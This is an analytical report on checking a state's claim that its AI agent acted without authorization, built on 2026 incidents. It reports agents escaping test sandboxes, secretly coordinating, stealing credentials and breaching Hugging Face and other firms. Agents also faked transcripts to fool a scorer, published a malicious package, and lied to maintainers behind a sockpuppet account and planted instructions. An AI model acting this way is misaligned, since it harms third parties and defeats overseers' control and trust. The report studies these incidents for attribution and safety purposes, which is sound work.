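# When a State Says Its AI Agent Acted Without Authorization: Checking the Claim, Deniability and Reassurance

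## What a state claims when it says an AI agent acted on its own

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a browser or a command line, to pursue a goal someone gives it, taking many steps without a person approving each one. When an agent does damage, the party that launched it, or that party's government, may say that nobody told or permitted it to do so. This is an unauthorized-action claim. AI companies made such claims in 2026, after their agents broke into other organizations' computers. Armed forces are developing agents to break into computers, and a government could make the same claim about one of those. Searches of the news up to early December 2026 found no government that had publicly said an agent in its own offensive operation acted without authorization.

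In an invented example, the customs system at a large port goes down one night, and its backups are gone. The foreign minister of the port's country calls the foreign minister of a rival state and asks why its cyber command attacked a civilian port. The rival minister replies that one of their AI agents was in the network to copy shipping records, that the agent had no orders to delete anything, that no officer approved the deletion, and that they have now switched the agent off. When the caller asks to see the orders, the rival minister says they are secret.

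The cyber command in this story is the operator, meaning the person, company or state body that launches an agent and gives it instructions. Attribution means deciding who is answerable for an incident. It has several layers, including whose system acted, who launched it and who ordered it, and investigators can settle one layer and remain stuck on the next. Plausible deniability is a state's ability to deny an act it ordered without anyone showing that it lied. States could get it long before AI agents existed. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists deniable networks for launching attacks among the ordinary equipment of state hackers, and notes that governments may direct or influence the criminal gangs they shelter. In these older cases, a state could deny that the hackers were its own. The minister in the story concedes that the agent was the state's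 and denies only that the state decided on the act.

The two ministers also had to track each other down by telephone. They would not have needed to if their governments had set up an incident channel, an agreed line for notifying each other of serious incidents. The victim might also have been notified before it began trying to find out who was responsible.

### Five events that fit the same sentence

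"Our agent exceeded its orders" can describe at least five different events. They differ mostly on the operator's side, in the instructions, the permissions and any human decision. The victim's own records begin when the agent arrives, so an analyst has to guess from network addresses, commands, altered files and times what order somebody gave in another country.

The minister described overreach on a real operation. In such a case, a commander authorizes an agent to enter certain systems and copy certain files, but it enters other systems or destroys files it was only supposed to copy. The victim sees a competent intrusion, perhaps through servers that its analysts already link to the rival's intelligence service, and then the damage. The rival intended everything except the damage, but a deleted backup looks the same whether or not an officer wanted it deleted.

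An agent can also escape from a test environment, which developers intend to keep cut off from real systems while they measure what the agent can do. An OpenAI agent reached the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face this way in July 2026. According to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, an analysis from August 2026, the models exploited numerous previously unknown software flaws in pursuit of a narrow test task. The victim may find the choice of target odd, since a test agent can go after material of no value to any spy, but the technique looks like the work of a very good hacking team. Defenders may well understand how the intruder got in before they have any idea what it was looking for.

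The claim is harder to judge when the instructions were careless or ambiguous, because nobody can say exactly where the order ended. US Army planning documents show how much an order can leave open. In *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, Biddle (2026) reports that Army Cyber Command is developing a primarily offensive platform, codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE, for agents that find their own way through networks and "neutralize" targets. Papers that the command circulated to possible contractors said neutralizing could include "disabling the threat completely or temporarily, deleting the threat from the target". An agent that deletes a database under that order has arguably obeyed it. Its government might sincerely regret the result and still be wrong to call it unauthorized.

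A third party may also hijack the agent, either by stealing the credentials that control it or by planting text in a file or web page that the agent reads and treats as an instruction (prompt injection). The victim's evidence then leads to the operator's servers and tools, so even good evidence can implicate the wrong state. Any traces the hijacker left are likely to be in the operator's activity log, the time-stamped record of the agent's instructions, actions and written reasoning, which the victim does not have.

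The remaining possibility, and the one the victim fears, is that a state orders the attack and then disowns it. Everything visible from the port could match the overreach case, including the servers. A planner who intends to use the excuse can also fake machine error by adding a few pointless targets or a string of failed attempts. Even when it isn't faked, clumsiness is a poor sign of accident. Google's threat intelligence group concluded in November 2026 that Russian-speaking hackers had run the first fully automated AI cyberattack. The attack was deliberate, yet according to Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, the hackers' tools gave up stealth for speed and left noisy traces. A victim can learn something about the attacker's tools from signs of heavy automation and a messy trail, but very little about anyone's intent.

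Outsiders sometimes cannot establish even the first layer of attribution, which is whose agent acted. Euronews' *Rogue AI agents tried and failed to hack US and Canadian government* (2026) describes attempts to hack US and Canadian government websites. The evidence pointed to agents from Google and OpenAI, but the researchers who studied it could not say with confidence who was responsible. If investigators can be left unsure whose agent it was, a victim's network records will rarely show what somebody had told the agent to do.

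### Five statements to check

A government that receives this claim does better to assess its five statements separately, because evidence for one may be worthless for another.

1. The agent was ours.
2. These were its orders.
3. The act departed from them.
4. No person approved or exploited it.
5. It has stopped and will not recur.

The victim can partly test ownership by comparing the servers and tools it found with those the operator admits to. An admission also has some credibility because it disadvantages the state that makes it.

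Claims about orders are harder to check. A written instruction helps only if it existed before the incident, and an operator also instructs an agent through the permissions it grants. If the cyber command forbade deletion in writing but gave the agent tools for wiping disks, the written order shows only the command's stated intent, and the victim may fairly ask why the agent had those tools.

Comparing the act with the orders may not settle whether the agent departed from them. Two honest readers could disagree about what an instruction to "neutralize" allows.

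The fourth statement also covers what officials allowed or accepted without signing an approval form. An officer may watch an agent exceed its limits and let it continue, or no one may be watching, and the service may later find files it never asked for and keep them. Hijacking complicates the statement because a person did exploit the agent, but not one of the operator's people. If a government has told its rival in good faith that no person was involved and later discovers a hijacking, it will have to correct itself, and the correction will look like a change of story. A state could also abuse the first three statements while keeping them true. It could put a narrow order on file, launch an agent that it knows tends to exceed such orders, and wait. Its statements about ownership, orders and the agent's departure from them would all be true, so investigators could expose the scheme only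 by asking what officials knew and expected.

When a diplomat says that an agent's activity "has stopped" and "will not recur", the first claim is about the present and the second is a prediction. The victim can look for the agent on its own network, but it must rely on the operator to know whether copies are running elsewhere. An operator that does not understand why its agent deleted the backups cannot honestly promise that the next one won't, even if it is sincere about the orders it gave.

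A victim needs several of these statements before it has reassurance, meaning acts and evidence that give it reason to believe an attack was not intended, has stopped and is unlikely to happen again. It may want them in a different order from the one in which they can be proved. On the first night, for example, whether the agent is still running matters more than what its orders were. Even if all five parts of the claim hold up, the state may still be legally responsible for the damage.

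### The nearest public case

Governments keep offensive cyber operations secret, so one could have told another privately that an agent exceeded its orders, even though no such claim is public. In the closest public case, the operator was a company and the victim was a government.

On September 24, 2026, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service portal, a public site with aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies. Accounts differ on when this happened. AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) gives July 18, citing Albanese. Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* gives June 18, and Knox (2026), in *Newly uncovered OpenAI attacks put more pressure on global leaders to act*, also says June. Australia learned of it only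 on September 10, nearly eight weeks after the July date or twelve weeks after June 18, from an email that OpenAI sent to a department's generic address.

OpenAI said that "our models took actions we did not intend", which is nearly the sentence from the invented telephone call. The agent's owner was easy to identify because OpenAI came forward; Australia's security agencies had not noticed the intrusion. Albanese could say only that he assumed the agent's task reflected a commercial interest in medicine spending. Australian ministers still accepted that the agent had gone beyond its instructions. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, compared the data to something behind a low fence, which the agent climbed after the site refused it information. "It wasn't asked to," he said. But the government was unsure what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing two days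 before the announcement.

There was no finding on whether a human approved the intrusion. Cory Alpert, a former Biden White House official, writes in the Lowy Institute article that nothing suggests Washington ordered it, and that OpenAI does not appear to have done so either. To prevent a recurrence, Australia closed the portal and moved the data itself. OpenAI shared details of the flaw its agent had found, and had already announced a framework for investigating and disclosing such cases. On September 29 it apologized for mishandling its response, and The News International's *OpenAI apologizes after rogue AI agent hacks Australian government website* (2026) reports that it also pledged funding and tighter safeguards.

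These conditions were about as easy as possible. The operator came forward, the two countries are allies, the data were not particularly sensitive, and nobody had to make an immediate decision. Australia still depended on the operator for most of what it knew. Accepting the explanation also did not settle the dispute. Marles agreed that the situation was unintended but called it "fundamentally unacceptable", and the government opened an inquiry that would consider, among other things, whether OpenAI could face criminal charges.

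### Company agents and military agents

The Australian case doesn't carry over very far to a cyber command, mainly because the agents have different purposes. An ordinary company has no business inside a foreign government's servers, so if its agent turns up there, the intrusion itself suggests that something went wrong. A military agent's job is to break in, so the victim loses this clue, the simplest it had. The dispute is then only about targets, effects and timing, such as which network the agent entered and whether it copied or deleted data.

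Companies can also open their files without unacceptable harm to themselves. OpenAI could brief Australian officials on its agent's behavior and give them details of the flaw. A cyber command that did the same might reveal to a rival its target list and an exploit still in use elsewhere. The minister who said the orders were secret may have given the true reason for the secrecy, but a lying government would give the same reason.

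Companies and state bodies also answer to different authorities. A company faces courts and regulators, although the rules are unsettled. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Johnson (2026) describes American lawmakers and lawyers debating whether to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (the main US anti-hacking statute), consumer-protection regulation or a new law, and reports that there is no clear-cut answer in existing law. When the operator is a state body, international law applies.

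In the United States, the two kinds of operator are moving closer together. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, that clear the way for their models to run on classified systems. In June, press reports suggested that the AI company Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency use its Mythos model in offensive operations. Just Security describes both, as well as a presidential memorandum of August 2026 that creates a program for private firms under federal control to carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups. The memorandum does not exclude AI agents.

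The program can target a group unless it is an institutional part of a foreign government or operates wholly under one's direction. If the intelligence agencies cannot show a government connection, the program may assume there is none. The gangs Lohn describes could therefore qualify, even though a host state directs or influences them without owning them. Suppose a contractor's agent exceeded its limits in an operation against one of these gangs and damaged a ministry's network. The foreign government would hear that a private firm's software had exceeded restrictions set in Washington while targeting criminals whom that government may have been using. Neither side would be keen to explain its part. Just Security recommends tamper-proof logs for any such operation and reports to Congress whenever one exceeds its scope. Those records would help check the statements about what the agent was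 ordered to do and whether it departed from those orders, but only if someone outside the operator's government saw them.

### When a malfunction looks like an attack

Analysts in China and the United States have both warned that a government may mistake an agent's malfunction for a deliberate act. Xiao Qian, who helps run a center for security studies at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues in a chapter of *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) that as systems become more autonomous and opaque, governments may find it harder to tell a technical malfunction from unintended escalation, or either from an attack. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, adds that governments that already distrust each other may have too little time and information to tell an accident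 from an attack before they retaliate.

The US publication Just Security warns that if operators lost control of agents with real offensive missions, the agents could set off an escalation that ends in direct military confrontation. Alpert asks readers to imagine a Russian or Chinese entity in OpenAI's place. He argues that Australia would then have assumed an adversary had made a political decision, and would have been right to assume so given what it knew. Australia had weeks to investigate, but leaders in a more acute crisis might have only minutes.

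These are forecasts, and none of the three writers cites a government that has mistaken a runaway agent for an attack. Alpert's nearest example is a different kind of failure. In September 2026, a false AI-generated intelligence assessment said a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear weapon components, and US forces were preparing to intercept it before officials traced the error. The substitution he proposes is still hard to dismiss, because the same intrusion would have been interpreted differently if the agent had a different owner, even though the victim's logs would be identical.

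A rival can also make the opposite mistake and too readily believe a government that ordered an attack and blames its agent. That excuse becomes more plausible if governments get used to hearing that agents misbehave. A direct line between governments does not remove the risk, but it lets the victim ask questions while the operator's records are fresh. Xiao proposes starting with designated AI emergency contact points in the relevant Chinese and American agencies, which could later grow into a fuller crisis channel.

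## OpenAI's agent in Hugging Face's systems, July 2026

Two months before Australia's announcement, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. This case is less like a dispute between states than the Australian one, because both parties were companies and neither wanted a quarrel, but it is much better documented. Each side published information from its own records, so readers can see how a claim of unauthorized action holds up when someone checks it.

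### From the test to the break-in

The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. In each task, the agent is told about a flaw in a target program and has to use it to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. In its technical report of August 26, 2026, OpenAI named two models that took part. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also on sale to the public. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model trained to be highly persistent and used by only a few employees. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure the most they could do. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages through an internal store called Artifactory.

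On July 8 and 9, agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. They also used Artifactory to leave each other messages, although OpenAI meant them to work alone. Several agents inferred that Hugging Face might host material about their tasks. On July 10, one found the exposed credentials of 14 Hugging Face users and shared them with the rest. The next day, agents used such credentials, along with flaws in how Hugging Face processes datasets, to run their own commands on its servers. By July 13, they had run code on 41 of the machines that process its datasets, collected credentials for its cloud and messaging systems, and downloaded four private code repositories.

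Published accounts of the attack's length differ because they cover different activities. According to Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the agents were inside its systems for about two and a half days, but their listed actions run from July 9 to July 13. The longer period apparently includes preparations on an outside server that the agents had taken over. OpenAI dates the compromise to July 11 to 13. Agents had also used a different Artifactory flaw in June to gain administrator rights, and OpenAI had blocked that flaw before the July escape.

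### Five days with no known attacker

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, shut the agents out on July 13, and disclosed the attack publicly three days later. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack that an autonomous agent system had run from beginning to end. The company did not know which model the agents used, but it mentioned that it could be a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an open model with none. It had reported the attack to law enforcement.

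Nothing in that account pointed to an accident. The intruder was skilled and fast, and Hugging Face had needed to separate real damage from what it called decoy activity. A government with the same evidence would reasonably have looked for a hostile intelligence service or a well-equipped gang.

On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. (OpenAI gives this date; Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives July 16.) OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, but only about agents tampering with OpenAI's own systems. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Hugging Face's own investigation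 had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account. OpenAI publicly acknowledged on July 21 that the agents were its own.

If someone had asked OpenAI on July 17 whether it was behind the attack, an honest spokesperson would probably have said no. A government could make the same mistake about its own agent and would find the denial much harder to retract. Once it has denied an attack and then admitted it, its rival has little reason to believe that the agent acted without orders. "We are checking" is a safer first answer, although it sounds evasive.

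### Who held which records

Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, largely from logs they had left on the outside server. With AI, it finished in hours what would usually take days. The commercial models it tried first refused the work because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it ran an open-weight model on its own machines. The reconstruction detailed what the agents had done but did not include what anyone had told them to do. OpenAI had those instructions, the agents' written reasoning and the records of its own staff's decisions.

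| Part of the claim | Hugging Face's evidence | OpenAI's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent was OpenAI's | An OpenAI server address and the outside storage account | Hugging Face's credentials among the agents' files |
| These were its orders | None | The test instructions |
| The act departed from them | The agents' actions | The limits in the instructions, and the agents' reasoning about them |
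| No person approved or exploited it | None | What staff saw and decided |
| It has stopped | No access after July 13 | Whether agents were still running elsewhere |

The matching credentials established whose agents they were. Hugging Face had not published the stolen credentials, so only someone with access to the attackers' files was likely to have the same ones. Each company had also prepared its records without reference to the other's.

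Separate records also make it harder for an operator to lie later. A doctored activity log has to match whatever the victim recorded out of thousands of actions, and the operator does not know which actions those are. A victim therefore has good reason to keep its detailed timeline private until it has the operator's version.

But even if the operator and the victim agreed completely about what the agents did, that would not prove what the agents were ordered to do. A dishonest operator could attach a harmless instruction to a genuine log, and nothing on the victim's side would contradict it. What the agents took provides some evidence about their orders. They downloaded a private archive of tasks from a related hacking test, which few spies would want, but also source code and credentials for the company's messaging platform, which almost any spy would want.

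Neither company had a complete view of whether the agents had stopped. Hugging Face saw the attack end on July 13, but agents kept attacking OpenAI's internal network until July 19. OpenAI's staff reported that all work with that family of research models had been shut down by July 23, then found another version still in use and shut it down on July 29. OpenAI was trying to stop its agents and had full control of its own computers, yet it needed more than a week to be sure they had stopped.

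### How the account grew

OpenAI (2026) first acknowledged the breach on July 21, describing it as an accident during a test. It wrote that the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions. A rival government would probably have believed that the models were OpenAI's, since admitting it did the company no good, but wondered whether the rest of the account was true. It might also have noticed a separate incident that OpenAI had described on July 20, in which a model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). That incident makes it more believable that the breach was an accident, but it also weakens any promise that it won't happen again.

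A week later, OpenAI added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more in other tests. It now described what it had called a "pre-release model" on July 21 as an internal prototype that it never meant to release, and said that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. In August it disclosed that a relative of its next model, Astra, had used material left over from the attack to regain administrator access inside OpenAI's own network. The July statement was still true, because that model had not exploited Hugging Face, but a suspicious reader would have concluded that OpenAI was choosing its words very carefully.

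On August 5, at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI revealed that the agents had cooperated through a secret message board, and that agents in training had been using such boards since May. The full reports followed on August 26, and they included what its own staff had seen:

- In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and getting onto the internet when they were not allowed to.
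- On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory to probe the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On July 5, after the agents had overloaded Artifactory, staff found that they had also taken administrator control of it. OpenAI repaired the system and resumed the tests on July 7.

The staff who led the July response did not know how significant the message board was. The headline of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) refers to these earlier events. OpenAI conceded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of the signs should have triggered an earlier response, but maintained that these were "dangerous actions that no human directed".

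A rival would find this version the most worrying. On July 21 the agents were said to have surprised OpenAI, but by the end of August it had emerged that OpenAI had seen its agents break out before and had restarted the tests. A state that hid a planned attack behind narrow orders might leave a similar record. The two cases would differ in what the staff expected, and OpenAI published little about that. One critic, in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, complains that the technical report contains essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models or the employees. OpenAI's blog post of the same day quotes the agents at some length, but not the people who decided that the tests could continue.

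Nearly all of this growth has an innocent explanation, which is that OpenAI was still finding out what had happened. OpenAI itself published the damaging facts about its staff, which a company trying to deceive would have been less likely to do. But a rival would see the same sequence as a series of retreats, each admitting a little more than the last. An operator can limit the harm by saying from the start what it has established and what it is still investigating. OpenAI did call its July 21 findings preliminary. Disclosures continued after the August reports, and Australia heard about its Medicare portal only in September.

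### The outside review

OpenAI also let outsiders examine part of its evidence. Two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. METR took no payment, but it accepted computing credits and used about $400,000 worth.

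The reviewers supported OpenAI's account of the orders. The instructions clearly limited each agent to the flaw named in its task and included a warning that it would fail if it tried another way. About 1,200 agents found the message board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Many recognized that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." This remark is good evidence that the attack departed from the orders, because the agent wrote it before anyone had a reason to prepare an excuse.

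The reviewers also found that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for clues about how OpenAI's scoring program worked, a stranger motive than OpenAI had first given. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks, but they expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and reject flags obtained that way, so they set out to learn how it worked. The program did not check the transcripts, and the agents could have submitted their flags days earlier and passed.

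Governments judging a state's explanation for an attack by its agents should probably give little weight to how odd the story is. For example, it would sound like a poor lie if a foreign minister said the agents had broken into a ministry to fool an examiner that did not exist.

OpenAI set the limits of the review. It chose the period, June 26 to July 13. Nearly all the transcripts come from the last week of that period, which may be why Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the starting date as July 7. The reviewers had seven questions, about matters such as the models involved, their instructions and how they cooperated. None was about what OpenAI's employees had known or approved. The agreement also excluded the company's safeguards, its own investigation and how training had produced the behavior. The reviewers could ask for data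 but could not search OpenAI's systems, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from what they published, except the basic terms of the engagement.

The evidence had weaknesses. The agents had looked for ways to falsify their transcripts to deceive the scorer, and had altered parts of about 7% of them. All the alterations METR found were small and obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI had wiped the earlier message board when it rebuilt Artifactory in early July. It copied the later board on July 20, by which time agents had enough control of the system to edit it, though METR thought it unlikely that they had done so. An activity log is normally good evidence because the people who might want to change it can't, but in this case the agents could change the records of their own activity.

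There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They did not catch the model lying, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had. METR also acknowledged that it depends on good relations with AI companies, and that the fear of discouraging others from inviting reviewers had affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions.

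A rival government could learn a lot from a review like this about the agents' orders and whether the agents broke them, but almost nothing about whether an official watched and let it happen. If the government could add only one question to the seven, it should ask whether an official did so.

### What outside authorities asked

The first public acknowledgement set off new calls for curbs on the technology, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026). Much of the US debate that followed was about which existing law, if any, covered an agent that nobody had told to hack. The European Commission could act more directly, because its AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act and since August 2026 has had the power to investigate AI developers and fine them up to 3% of their yearly sales.

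In October the office sent requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose model had got into the systems of three outside organizations during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The Commission also wanted more detail on the breaches, including whether they had affected any organization based in the EU.

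On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that these could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission may not have the authority to go further, because the AI Act exempts research and both companies' agents escaped during tests. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

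The Commission's questions are mostly about prevention, and a regulator can ask them without deciding whether anyone meant harm. A government harmed by a rival's agent could usefully do the same. It may never establish what the rival's officers intended, but it can ask how they tested the agent, who was monitoring it and which other systems it entered, and compare some of the answers with its own records. It can't impose a fine as the Commission can, because no regulator has authority over a rival's cyber command.

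### If the operator had been a cyber command

If the agents had belonged to a military cyber unit and had broken into a rival state's ministry during a test, the July 20 exchange that solved the case would probably not have happened. OpenAI's staff found another organization's credentials and told that organization to change them, which is routine courtesy between companies. A cyber unit that found a rival ministry's passwords among its agent's files would be tempted to keep them. The ministry might say nothing publicly about the break-in, to avoid showing what it had detected, leaving each side with half of the evidence and unaware of the other half.

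OpenAI's agents went after material about a test, which made it easier to believe that a test had gone wrong. That clue might also be missing in a military case. A military unit may well train its agents on a copy of a network it expects to attack. An agent that escaped from that test environment and went looking for answers could end up in the real network, searching for the same things a spy would.

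The ministry would also have trouble investigating. If commercial models refused to analyze the attack, as they did for Hugging Face, the ministry would need a capable model of its own or have to ask a foreign company for an exception and send that company the evidence. The company might be working with the rival's armed forces.

The operator's evidence would be even weaker. A cyber unit could invite reviewers, but they would be security-cleared people from its own country, and the rival would have no reason to trust them. The unit also couldn't hand over full transcripts without revealing secrets. It might offer at most the test instructions and a short extract of the log, and the ministry could check only the extract.

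Hugging Face also had time. The public waited five days to learn who was responsible and almost six weeks for a full account. In the meantime, the company repaired its servers and its chief executive thanked OpenAI for its cooperation. A government whose ministry had been hit would be under pressure to respond within those first five days, when the evidence suggested a capable and deliberate attacker. For the first four of those days, OpenAI did not know that the agents were its own.

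## Test agents at Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI had limited each of its test agents in writing to one named flaw, so breaking into Hugging Face was plainly outside the instructions. Within two weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most capable AI models, reported that their own test agents had attacked third parties. Neither had set a similar limit in writing. Both made it clear that nobody had approved the attacks, but it is much less clear whether the agents broke their instructions.

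### Anthropic's three incidents, and then a fourth

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's first statement, Anthropic began searching its records for test agents that had reached the internet when they shouldn't have been able to. It published the results a week later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Among 141,006 test runs, it found six in which agents broke into real systems belonging to three organizations. The earliest of the six dated from April.

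As in OpenAI's test, the agents were looking for hidden flags, in environments built by Irregular, an outside testing firm. Anthropic told each agent in the prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the access open.

Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models. Irregular had invented a target company whose name matched the web address of a real one. When the agents had trouble reaching the invented company, they attacked the real one, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic considered this the most serious harm. In another run, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a different company's application, but stopped when it worked out that its target was real.

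In the remaining run, Mythos 5 found a document with instructions for the fictional company's staff to install a package from PyPI, the public registry for Python software. No such package existed, so the agent decided to publish a malicious one under that name. It wrote in its reasoning that on the real internet this would be a real attack, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then decided that the setting was staged, partly because it didn't recognize the authorities that had issued the websites' genuine security certificates, and partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, which was the correct year.

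The agent took more than 1,300 actions between its remark about a real attack and publishing the package, so it didn't act in haste. It needed an email address to register with PyPI, and it thought it needed a phone number to get one, so it tried to find money to buy a number. PyPI removed the package after about an hour, but 15 outside systems had already run it. One belonged to a security company, and the agent used credentials from that machine to get into the company's database.

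Anthropic revised its account in September. It had found a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 took over a third party's machine and read one person's private information. That made seven runs in all. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Anthropic added that in the most aggressive of the Opus 4.7 runs, the agent had downloaded all the users' email addresses and deleted a user's account.

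The bigger change was in the explanation. In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which it said had believed they were attacking a simulation. In September, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased toward that belief, and that it should not have made such strong claims about their beliefs from their statements alone. A rival government that accepted the July explanation would have been relying on one that Anthropic itself dropped within about two months.

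### What the prompts left out

The statement "you have no internet access" was an incorrect description of the test environment, not a ban on using the internet. An agent that finds a working connection has learned that its operator made a mistake, but it has not yet disobeyed anyone. None of Anthropic's prompts specified which systems the agent could attack or limited where it could look for the flag.

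The agents dealt with this silence in different ways. Opus 4.7 recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, because the names matched and the exercise network could reach it. Anthropic later replayed the run and stopped it at various points to ask whether the agent was authorized to be in the company's systems. The agent answered yes 75% of the time, but when asked who had granted the authorization, it conceded every time that it had none.

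The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target and could no longer finish the task. It tried to give up, then tried seven more times during the run, but the command didn't work because of another configuration error. Its operator had unintentionally given it an impossible task and no way to stop. That doesn't excuse breaking into a stranger's computer, but "the agent went beyond what we asked" seems to understate the operator's part in what happened.

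Anthropic also replayed parts of the incidents with clearer instructions. A note from the operator prohibiting access to the real company stopped Opus 4.7 completely. Mythos 5 was harder to stop. A reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope worked 90% of the time when it was the last thing the agent had read, but only 40% of the time after three more turns. A sentence about scope would probably have prevented some of the harm, but the incident runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so an operator could not have relied on one sentence given at the start.

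A government whose agent had worked from prompts like these could truthfully tell its rival that nobody ordered the attack. It would have trouble claiming that the agent disobeyed orders, because it could not point to an order the agent had broken. Anthropic wrote in July that attacking an external system was in line with the task it had set, and a suspicious reader could quote that statement against such a claim.

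### Months before anyone knew

Anthropic did not learn of the January break-in until August, when it was gathering transcripts for an outside review. Its July search, which it began only because OpenAI had publicly disclosed an attack by its own agents, had missed the break-in. The two victims that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had not noticed anything. OpenAI could have honestly denied its agents' attack for a few days, but Anthropic could have honestly denied the January break-in for months. An intelligence service would be in the same position as Anthropic if it kept logs of its agents' activity but nobody read them.

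Using an outside firm made it harder to say who had told the agents what. Anthropic wrote the prompt, while Irregular chose the fictional company and built the network. Anthropic blamed the open connection on a misunderstanding between the two companies. The agents could have ended up with a working connection and an instruction to break in without anyone at either company deciding to attack anyone, or even knowing that an attack was possible.

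OpenAI, another customer, disclosed that Irregular had notified it on July 29 of an incident with OpenAI models in the same sort of test. Johnson reports that Irregular also told OpenAI about related incidents involving other AI developers in the same test environment. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the firm waited to publish its findings until its customers had commented, out of respect for their processes. That is ordinary courtesy toward clients, but a defense contractor would be under much stronger pressure to stay silent, so a victim might never hear from the people who configured the agent's network.

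Anthropic has at least agreed to an outside review with wider terms than OpenAI's. METR, which also examined the Hugging Face attack, is allowed to read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to Anthropic employees, who have permission to share confidential information. The reviewers could therefore ask what the staff knew, which OpenAI's agreement did not cover.

### AISI's agents and the open-source project

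AISI's case is closer to that of a state claiming its agent acted without authorization, because the operator was part of a government and had to explain what its own agents had done to other people. In Australia's dispute with OpenAI, the government was the victim.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge on seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between July 25 and 28. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* notes that AISI had given its agents internet access deliberately, whereas Anthropic's agents had it by accident. AISI wanted its agents to be able to download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

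In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 searched GitHub for words related to the challenge, found an unrelated open-source project, and apparently mistook it for part of the test. It proposed a change containing hidden malicious code, created a second account to pose as another user supporting it, and emailed the maintainers under invented names. It also planted hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant reading the project's pages.

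*Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) reproduces part of the AISI technical paper's account of what happened next. Someone warned publicly that the change contained malware. The agent replied, "Nothing in my PR [pull request, a proposed code change] downloads or executes anything." It then planned to post a supporting comment from the second account a few minutes later, so that the comment would look independent. A suspicious member of the public opened the code on an isolated machine, and a human maintainer refused to approve the change. AISI found no real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

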